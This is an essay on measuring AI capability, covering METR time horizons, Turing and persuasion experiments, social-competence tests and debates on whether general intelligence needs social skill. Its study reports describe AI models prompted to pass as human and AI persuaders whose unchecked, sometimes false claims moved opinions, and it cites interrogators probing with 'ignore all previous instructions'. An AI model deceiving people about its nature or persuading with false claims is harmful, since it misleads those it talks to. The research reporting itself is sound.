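p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

- p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task of length t.
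- h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h.
- β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent with a 50% time horizon (h) of two hours and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour. If β were 2, its 80% horizon would be one hour. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore deserve quite different levels of trust.

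A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human professionals, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's professionals come to each task with little context, so METR suggests thinking of them as new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

### Where the measurements stand

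In METR's 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. The longest horizon among AI models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new task suite in January, the estimates were fairly stable, with most new values within the old margins of error.

By May 2026 the models had outgrown the new suite as well. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Researchers can't estimate the task length at which an agent starts to fail unless the suite has enough tasks that long. In June, METR published three measurements for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not regard them as robust.

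METR responded by finding longer tasks. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026); the full title continues that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks far longer than the old ones and some more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

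Exponential growth in the length of tasks AIs can complete does not necessarily mean exponential growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Outside that range, the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time is close to a straight line, so the recent doublings are easier to compare with one another than with the earlier ones.

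### A bundle of narrow tools

MIRI uses the term "Kludge AI" for a product that combines the best available narrow programs. MIRI expects such a product to be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. With enough programs, it could pass any test that consists of a fixed list of jobs.

MIRI concedes that people have a similar profile, since most are terrible or mediocre at nearly everything. Unlike people, though, the Kludge AI may be unable to apply what it learns in one area to another, or to solve a problem it wasn't built for. Adams and colleagues give the example of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson would have needed extensive reprogramming to do insurance or call-centre work, which they compare to performing brain surgery on an employee before each new kind of task.

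One reply is that people also rely on narrow tools. Nobody considers an accountant less intelligent for using a spreadsheet. A decade before the employment test, Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, predicted general programs that would use specialised ones as tools, "much like humans do". On this view, what matters is whether something in the bundle can choose the right tool and notice when none of them fits. In his 2008 slides, Nilsson asks whether some combination of skills would amount to human-level AI, and leaves the question open.

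How much the objection matters depends on what the definition is for. A firm that needs its records moved won't care whether it has bought one program or forty until the work changes and someone has to pay for another. The employment test could deal with this by including jobs invented after the system was finished and counting any help from engineers against the system. That would bring the learning condition, which Nilsson left in his recommendations, back into the test.

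### A list that never closes

The set of jobs also changes while researchers are trying to automate it, so a system that could do all the paid work of 2005 might fail at much of the work of 2026.

Individual tasks also lose their value as evidence of general intelligence when a specialized machine can perform them. Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, but the machine that later mastered chess could do nothing else. MIRI gives a similar example in Google's self-driving car, which depended on detailed maps that people had made of the roads beforehand. An AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken such a car as proof of general intelligence, without imagining that anyone would map the roads for it.

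Mitchell's objection about the bar exam applies to vocational exams too. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* explains that tests for humans are designed to tell people apart. A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can recognise a cow, because every candidate can.

Morris and her co-authors accept that nobody can list every task, and propose a "living benchmark" that people keep adding tasks to. A verdict therefore holds only for the tasks included on a given date, though the same is true of a professional qualification. This limit is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to name the day human-level AI arrived.

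### Half-reliable success

A 50% horizon is a poor guide to which jobs a system could take over, because any employer would consider an accountant who gets only half the accounts right incompetent. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, and says the two have followed very similar trends. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

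A 50% success rate is also ambiguous, because an agent might have an even chance on every task, or might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that included its estimated horizon at the time, 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

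This limits how much a firm can gain by letting an agent try again. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But GPT-5 always fails a third of the tasks, so even with a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, the figure would be only 62.5%. However, a manager who learned which tasks were which could hand over the third that GPT-5 reliably completes and stop checking that work closely.

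An AI system that succeeds only about half the time is not competent at a job, but it can still be worth paying for. A program that fails a test can easily be discarded, but if an assistant deletes the original records before checking the copies, it may be impossible to try again.

### Work that no program can score

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that software can check. METR's own account supports the critics' complaint that such tasks leave out work with other people. METR acknowledges that jobs "tend to require interacting with other people" and that algorithms cannot score much of what counts as success in them. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

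The pattern of growth may still hold outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends. But the horizons differed, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A system with a 16-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in another part of the same job.

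OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses records of real work to estimate how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them.

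On those figures, the 50% horizon is at most a few hours for OpenAI's tasks and at least 16 hours for METR's. The two numbers concern different models, and OpenAI's researchers presumably know their projects, so a task that takes one of them three hours might take METR's contractors much longer. That would explain part of the gap, though nobody has shown that it explains all of it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the gap to task selection. He argues that evaluators choose clearly defined problems because they need to score the results mechanically, and that forecasters then extrapolate the trend to all kinds of work. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Even so, success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks more than doubled in seven months.

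METR's November update addresses part of this criticism. Newsroom America describes one task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and another in which models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks need judgement, but neither requires an agent to deal with a colleague who has stopped answering messages.

Nilsson's list includes jobs that involve dealing with people, such as receptionist, tour guide, retail salesperson and marriage counsellor. Success in these jobs is harder to measure than success in programming, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a couple's relationship has improved.

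## What social competence is and how it is tested

An AI office assistant needs three parts of social competence to settle a dispute between two colleagues over a missed deadline. It has to understand both people, for instance by realising that one is embarrassed and the other expects to be blamed. It has to follow the norms of the situation, which in most firms means speaking to each of them in private and not copying in the whole department. It also has to achieve a result that depends on them, because the dispute ends only when they agree to work together again. A system can manage one of these parts and fail another, and most tests measure only one.

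### From Thorndike to DeepMind

All three parts appear in an early definition. Thorndike's *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), a magazine article for general readers, defined social intelligence as the ability to "understand and manage men and women, boys and girls" and "to act wisely in human relations". Managing people means getting results through them. Acting wisely includes following norms but is a vaguer idea, since it is sometimes wise to be deliberately rude.

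Thorndike, an educational psychologist, distinguished social intelligence from mechanical intelligence, which concerns things such as boats and lathes, and abstract intelligence, which concerns ideas and symbols. He thought that someone who is good at one is usually above average at the others, with many exceptions. The best mechanic in a factory, for example, may fail as a foreman. He expected people to be more consistent within social intelligence, and guessed that a successful politician would usually have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man.

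Burnell and colleagues divide social cognition, one of the ten faculties in their framework, into social perception, theory of mind and social skills. Social perception is the ability to interpret cues such as facial expressions, tone of voice and body language. Together with theory of mind, it makes up the understanding of others. They define social skills as the ability to recognise, understand and act according to social norms, and list four:

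- Cooperation is working with others toward common goals.
- Negotiation is working with others when goals conflict.
- Deception is misleading others in order to achieve goals.
- Persuasion is influencing what others think or do.

These four don't fit the definition very well. A lie told to win a contract usually breaks a norm, and a rude person can still be persuasive. In all four, success depends on how somebody else responds. It is therefore clearer to treat norms and results as separate parts.

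### The fraudster, the script and the tactless expert

Social competence doesn't require kindness or feelings. A skilled fraudster who talks a pensioner out of her savings has a good deal of it. He notices that she is lonely, works out what she will believe and imitates the manners of a bank official. He may sound sympathetic while feeling nothing for her.

The fraudster looks less competent over a longer period, because he can get nothing more from his victim once she finds out. A firm, by contrast, needs an assistant that colleagues will still deal with next year. A test that ends when the money changes hands would not measure these longer-term effects.

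A scripted program can follow social norms without understanding the person it is talking to. A customer-service program that begins every reply by thanking the customer for choosing the company follows the norms of most such conversations. But if a man writes to cancel a ticket because his wife has died, the same sentence is offensive, and the program cannot detect this. Fluent, courteous conversation is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Language models are far more flexible than a script, so finding a message they would misjudge takes much more work.

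A test that records only behaviour can't tell whether a tactless expert fails to understand how others feel or disregards social norms. For example, an engineer might tell a colleague in front of a client that the colleague's design will fail. She may know how ashamed he will be and not care about the norm, or she may have no idea that he minds, but she would behave the same way in both cases. She may also get the design fixed that afternoon but lose his help on the next project.

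Being accepted by people is different from having social ability, because it depends on the people as well as on the system. If the two colleagues would refuse a ruling from any machine, the assistant will fail no matter how well it understands them. Their refusal is a good reason not to buy the assistant, but it isn't evidence that the assistant lacks ability. Experimenters can separate acceptance from ability by not telling people whether they are talking to a machine.

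### Faces, stories and false beliefs

Thorndike expected social intelligence to be hard to test. He suggested showing a child photographs of women's faces and asking which lady was worried, or which one the child would ask for help, but he doubted that pictures could replace real people. He thought social intelligence needs "human beings to respond to" and time to adapt, with face, voice and gesture as tools. He considered it easy to see in a nursery or a salesroom but hard to see in a laboratory. Psychologists still tried to measure it, and Landy, in *History, Her Story*, describes most of their work up to the early 1960s as a "largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with one popular but "ill-conceived" test from 1926.

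The best-known written test of theory of mind is the false-belief story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the box has confused what he knows with what Sally knows. Most children answer correctly from about age four.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's newest language models answered most stories of this kind correctly. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, soon showed that small changes to the stories could produce wrong answers. In one standard story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model he tested still answered that she expected chocolate.

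Those models are long out of date, but Ullman's objection applies to any test that a system may have seen in training. Versions of the classic stories are all over the internet, so a model could learn that the right answer is usually the place where the object used to be, without representing anyone's beliefs. Altering the story is a good way to expose this shortcut.

However, a wrong answer to an altered story doesn't prove that a system lacks theory of mind. People also misread puzzles that closely resemble ones they know, so a fair comparison needs human scores on the altered stories too. A system that answered hundreds of new variations correctly, including some in which the character's belief is true, would probably have learned something about beliefs.

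Burnell and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that existing benchmarks could not reliably measure the cognitive abilities of AI systems. One reason is that many of the good benchmarks are fully public. Neither high scores on old stories nor the failures of 2023 can settle whether current models have theory of mind.

Even a perfect score would show only part of the ability to understand others, which is itself only part of social competence. The test taker reads in the story who was in the room and who saw the marble move. The office assistant would have to find out the equivalent facts from two people who each leave something out, and then decide what to say to them.

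### The Turing test as a social test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a very general measure of intelligence. But the machine can pass only by changing what the judge believes, so the test also measures whether it can get a result that depends on others.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a Turing test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. In each game, an interrogator held two conversations at once on a split screen, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and after five minutes said which was human. This three-party design is probably harder for a machine than a single conversation, because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with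 a real person. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

Jones and Bergen gave some of the models a detailed persona to adopt. The others received background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The win rate is how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| System | Persona | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
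|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators could not tell the difference, the win rate would be about 50%. Careless guessing could also produce this rate, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators usually recognised it, so they were not just guessing. With the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

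The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture. Jones and Bergen prompted the model to leave out full stops, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world. They chose this persona after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%.

Jones and Bergen don't think it matters whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt. They argue that a developer could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt, and that ELIZA's programmers also deserve the credit for its successes. They are right if the question is whether a system can pass as human, but the prompt matters a great deal if the question is whether the system understands others. Interrogators were suspicious of a witness who knew too much, and not knowing something was one of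 the best signs of a real person. The prompt dealt with this suspicion in advance. When the models had to work out for themselves what a stranger would find convincing, they did much worse.

The interrogators treated the game mainly as a social test. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%, but they asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Few interrogators said something strange or tried a standard trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but those who did were the most accurate.

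A sceptic could object that the models passed by superficial tricks of spelling and grammar. Jones and Bergen partly accept this, since interrogators gave linguistic style as a reason more often than any other. They reply that tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the machine had to appear more human than a real person in each game. But if interrogators judge by style, a machine with the more convincing style will still beat a real person. ELIZA won some of its games because interrogators found it sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

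Passing a five-minute Turing test shows that a system can achieve one unusual social goal, convincing a stranger that it is human. It also shows some grasp of the norms of casual chat, although a persona who says very little has few chances to break them. Failing shows even less, since the real people whom judges mistook for the machine when comparing them with GPT-4.5 presumably have ordinary social competence.

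Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4.5's success "barely made the news" and connects this with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redefine real intelligence whenever a machine meets the existing definition. This may partly explain the limited coverage, but there are also good reasons to give the test less weight. Jones and Bergen themselves call it a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

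### Persuading strangers

Persuasion is easier to measure than most social outcomes because an experimenter can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine.

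In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Some participants instead had a neutral chat with an AI about a non-political topic. This group is the baseline for the effects below.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
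|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

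The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. The coaching tool let returning debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed their partner's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, their score rose by about one point, which could easily be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect, and none was larger than the AI's average effect.

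The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

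The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

Writing quickly is a real advantage in a text conversation, so the AI's success is genuine. But it came partly from the volume of claims the AI made, which makes it weaker evidence that the AI understands people. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, whoever it was talking to. It may have chosen different facts for different people, but the experiment gave it little reason to. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. If paying close attention to the other person brings no benefit, the results can't show who is good at it.

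The slowed-down AI still tied with the coached debaters, a high standard, but it seems to have needed more claims to do so. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made fewer than five afterwards, compared with the slowed AI's 12. The debaters may have used each claim more effectively, or each extra claim may add less when there are already many. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

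Hackenburg and colleagues tested behaviour as well as opinions. Each participant in the fourth experiment received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. They did not repeat the test with a slowed-down AI, so it is less clear how much of its lead came from volume.

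Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. The rating describes how the AI seemed to them and, as with the fraudster, is no evidence of feelings. It may also be weak evidence of understanding, because people who have just given money may think well of whoever persuaded them.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among people who re-rated their opinions five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

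An office differs from these experiments in ways that could favour people. The participants had volunteered for paid studies and did not know their persuaders. All the conversations were in text. A colleague of ten years may persuade others because they trust her, and she can see when she should stop talking. Hackenburg and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they cite other studies in which video and attentive listening added little.

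### Negotiation and cooperation

Settling a dispute takes more than persuasion. In Hackenburg's experiments, the participants had no demands of their own and the persuader had nothing to concede. In a negotiation, each side has to find out what the other would accept, usually without revealing its own limits. Making 37 claims in a conversation might help a negotiator or reveal too much. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that experienced negotiators, among others, might do better against AI than the groups they tested.

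A negotiation test is fairly easy to score, but what it measures depends on how it is scored. Suppose the assistant represents one department and a human manager represents another, and they have to divide a meeting room and a van. The assistant's department values the room at 8 and the van at 2, while the manager's department values them at 3 and 7.

| Outcome | Assistant's department | Manager's department | Total |
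|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant gets the room, manager gets the van | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Assistant gets both | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Assistant gets the van, manager gets the room | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Counting only the assistant's own value suits a test of hard bargaining, because the assistant then does best by taking everything. To test cooperation, one would count the total value, since the assistant then does best by finding out what the manager wants and making the trade.

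The scores also depend on whether the assistant will deal with the manager again. It can take both in a single round without consequence, but over 20 rounds the manager would remember and might refuse to deal with it. A long series of rounds is therefore a better test of all three parts of social competence, since the assistant has to learn what the manager values, follow the norms of fair dealing and still reach agreements. It is also harder to pass with a shortcut, because the manager can change tactics.

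### The OECD's social interaction scale

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to cover all of social competence with one scale. The scale is one of nine AI Capability Indicators that the OECD released in June 2025, each running from level 1 to level 5.

The social scale has seven dimensions. Three describe the setting: whether the system has a body, whether it remembers past interactions and whether it has a distinct identity. The other four are social communication, affective skills, social perception and social problem solving.

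- At level 1, a system can detect that someone is present and give scripted responses.
- At level 2, it can recognise individuals and apply past experience to recurring problems, but struggles with groups.
- At level 3, it can infer what people intend and manage simple group situations, such as taking turns at a road junction.
- At level 4, it can interpret motives, attract a waiter's attention and decide when to interrupt a group.
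- At level 5, it can fit into any social setting and learn new norms as it goes.

By these descriptions, a system would probably need to be at level 4 to settle the dispute between the two colleagues. The scale covers understanding, norms and results, but it isn't a test that a system can take. The researchers found relatively few benchmarks for the full complexity of social interaction, so they judged well-known systems against the descriptions. They also warn that people tend to believe an AI system is socially responsive even when it isn't, which is another reason to be careful with the empathy ratings in the donation experiment.

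The OECD puts ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at level 2. It has strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot AIBO is also at level 2. It has a body, basic perception and a basic identity, but is worse than ChatGPT at solving social problems. A firm looking for a mediator would learn little from their shared rating. Counting a missing body against ChatGPT also makes the scale stricter than a definition that covers only non-physical work.

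The OECD adds that AI "lacks theory of mind" and can't infer social intentions. This is its experts' judgement, not a test result, and it fits poorly with the OECD's own language scale, which places ChatGPT at a level that includes some social reasoning.

The ratings also don't cover any models released since November 2024, when the experts finalised them (OECD, 2025). Keeping the indicators up to date is one of the team's two priorities for 2026, according to *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice on Futurium, a European Commission website.

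Still, the age of the ratings doesn't explain every disagreement between the tests. GPT-4o was also in Jones and Bergen's experiment, where without a persona it passed as human less often than ELIZA. But it was one of the six models that Hackenburg and colleagues used as persuaders, which together moved opinions further than world-champion debaters did.

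## Whether general intelligence requires social competence

People disagree about whether an AI system would be generally intelligent if it could prove new theorems but was very bad at persuasion, negotiation and manners. Those who say it would not be can argue from how human intelligence evolved, how people acquire their abilities, or how much of what people do involves others.

### The argument from origin

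1. Human intelligence evolved largely to handle social life.
2. If an ability evolved for a purpose, nothing can have the ability without being good at that purpose.
3. Therefore, general intelligence requires social competence.

The classic case for the evolutionary premise is the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's *The social function of intellect* (1976). Humphrey was puzzled that apes reason impressively in the laboratory, yet he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full reasoning powers on a practical problem. He spent two months watching gorillas and thought they led the simplest lives of any animal in the forest. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with probes, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying. One researcher who tried it could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to stick it, and did better by imitating an experienced chimpanzee.

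Humphrey concluded that apes need their intelligence to deal with one another. Each ape has to keep the group together while outmanoeuvring the other members, who react to whatever it does. He thought Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. The rivals also belong to the same breeding population, so any inherited gain in cleverness spreads, and every ape then faces cleverer rivals.

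In 1992, Robin Dunbar compared 38 primate genera and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex, a region involved in memory and learning, relative to the rest of the brain. Researchers call the resulting theory the social brain hypothesis.

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, challenged the social brain hypothesis with a much larger sample of more than 140 species. After they controlled for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size, but group size, social system and mating system did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests that this may be because fruit is scattered and often has to be removed from a skin, which may take more thought, and because it provides more of the energy that a large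 brain uses.

Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, replied with a review of 44 analyses and found that the two sides had been measuring different things. Relative brain size, meaning brain size for a given body size, correlates mostly with diet. The neocortex ratio that Dunbar used correlates with social life in all six studies that tested this. Performance on cognitive tests also correlates more closely with the neocortex and absolute brain size than with relative brain size. On this view, DeCasien's result is better evidence of which species can sustain a large brain than of what they use it for. The reply is good, although Shultz and Dunbar admit that researchers may have left negative findings unreported, which would make the pattern look stronger than it is.

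Other researchers find a role for both factors. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, used a method that allows for species that have not yet adapted to a recent change in their way of life. Leaf eating was associated with smaller brains, and complex mating systems with larger ones. But group size had a slight negative effect, which does not fit the simplest version of the social brain hypothesis. Results from behavioural tests are also mixed. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes a comparison of 567 animals from 36 species, in which self-control was associated with a varied diet but not with group size.

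Comparisons between species are weak evidence about why humans became so clever. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out that large brains may have made large groups possible instead of the other way round. It describes a simulation in which individuals get energy by solving problems alone, with a partner or against others. Brains and bodies of human size evolve when 60% of the problems are solitary, 30% are cooperative and 10% are contests between groups. None are contests between individuals, although individuals outwitting each other was central to Humphrey's account. Cooperation actually makes brains smaller in the model, because individuals can rely on their partners' skills. However, researchers chose these percentages to match human brain and body sizes, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no independent data to check them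 against, so this possible history may not be the real one.

Social life probably did contribute to human intelligence, but the word "largely" goes further than this evidence allows.

The premise that an ability stays tied to its original purpose is even weaker. Humphrey himself thought that essentially the same intelligence later produced philosophy and science. DeCasien suggests that the reuse may have gone in the opposite direction, with technical skill evolving first and later being applied to social life. In either case, an ability can be useful for things other than its original purpose, and it may be possible to build it without that purpose. For instance, Humphrey thought that social life taught apes to plan several moves ahead, but a chess engine does this without understanding anything about its opponent.

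Even if both premises were true, the argument would apply only to minds that evolved as ours did. Engineers could take it as a hint about how to train an AI, but it doesn't set a condition that the finished system must meet.

### The argument from acquisition

1. People gain most of their abilities by learning from others.
2. Learning from others requires social competence.
3. Any general intelligence has to gain its abilities in the same way.
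4. Therefore, general intelligence requires social competence.

The best-known evidence about human learning on this question comes from *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, in which Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes. One of them, for example, involved keeping track of which cup held a reward while the experimenter moved the cups. The social tests covered copying a solution, understanding gestures and working out what someone intended.

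On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right, while the two ape species got between 33% and 36%. Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on both kinds of test. Tomasello, who also worked on the original experiment, thinks children have special social skills from early on, which let them learn the rest from their culture.

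The tie on the physical tests is less surprising than it looks because, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers deliberately chose children at an age when their physical skills are about the same as a chimpanzee's. Older children would have outperformed the chimpanzees on both the physical and social tests. The experiment shows that children pull ahead socially first, as the theory predicts. It can't show that the social lead causes the later technical one, since language might contribute to both. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others also objected that humans ran all the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species.

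People almost certainly learn most of what they know from others. Few adults could work out long division or how to make bread if nobody had shown them.

Some ways of learning from other people take more social competence than others. A toddler learning from an adult has to notice what the adult is looking at and guess what the adult is trying to do. A student alone with a textbook needs much less social competence, and a language model in training never interacts with the people who wrote its data.

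Human text may therefore already supply much of what social learning supplies, because it records the results of thousands of years of people teaching and correcting one another. A model can learn from the proofs, recipes, arguments and apologies in that text without having to learn socially itself, for example by following a pointing finger.

But some knowledge is never written down, such as an experienced assistant's sense of which expense claims will cause trouble. Readers who misunderstand a book also can't get it to correct them or explain the point differently. Companies partly make up for this by having people rate a model's answers and training it on the ratings, though this is still very different from an apprenticeship.

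Text also can't contain what nobody has discovered. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2023), by Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, builds the best-developed case for a social route to AI on this limit. It argues that the bottleneck in AI is moving from absorbing existing data to generating new data. In nature, they say, interacting agents generate new data constantly, because rivals force each other to find new strategies and cultures preserve the ones that work. They also give examples from AI, such as the systems that mastered the strategy game StarCraft II with the help of many agents playing one another.

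In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton agree that human data will not be enough, but they expect new data to come from AI systems acting in all kinds of environment and learning from the consequences. A system can learn whether a mathematical proof is correct from a proof-checking program, for example, without interacting with another agent. Other agents are therefore a useful source of new data but not the only one. Some of the multi-agent examples are also barely social, since a program that plays chess against a copy of itself has an opponent but no norms to learn and no teacher.

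So the argument fails at the premise that every general intelligence must learn as people do. If that premise were true, social competence would be necessary for general intelligence. Without it, the argument supports only a claim about one route to building AI, though that route may be a good one.

A more modest social requirement is still justified, because some knowledge, including many of a firm's real procedures, exists only in other people's heads. An AI that is supposed to learn a job the way a new employee does must be able to ask sensible questions, judge whom to ask, and understand a vague or irritated answer.

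### The argument from scope

1. A human-level AI must be able to do the things that people do.
2. Much of what people do involves other people.
3. Doing those things well requires social competence.
4. Therefore, a human-level AI must be socially competent.

Labour-market data support the claim that much human activity is social. The economist David Deming found in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012, while jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but less interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that required both mathematical and social skills.

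Later experiments suggest that social skill causes better results, rather than just being common in well-paid jobs. For *Team Players* (2021), Ben Weidmann and Deming randomly assigned each person to several teams and predicted each team's performance from its members' individual skills. Some people consistently made their teams do better than predicted. These people scored higher than others on a test of social intelligence but not on IQ. Weidmann and Deming estimate that social skill improves a team's performance about as much as IQ does.

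A machine may not need social skills to do the same work as people. Deming's explanation is that social skills make it easier for specialists to trade tasks with one another. A system that could do every specialist's part would have fewer tasks to trade. Firms can also redesign work to take people out of it. Supermarkets automated much of a cashier's job without building a machine that can make conversation, and if programs handled both the buying and the selling of office supplies, neither program would need social skills.

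Some work cannot be treated this way because its purpose is to bring about a change in another person. A mediator has failed if the two colleagues still refuse to work together, and no redesign can remove them from the task. The same is true of much of teaching, nursing and management, and of most of what people do outside work, such as raising children. A machine might do such work by methods no human would use, but if it did the work reliably, it would be socially competent by any useful definition.

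This is the strongest of the arguments, but its conclusion is about human-level AI, not general intelligence. The conclusion also depends on which human activities a definition includes. A definition limited to mathematics and programming can leave out most social competence, though "human-level" would then be a misleading name because the definition covers so little of human life.

### The solitary scientist

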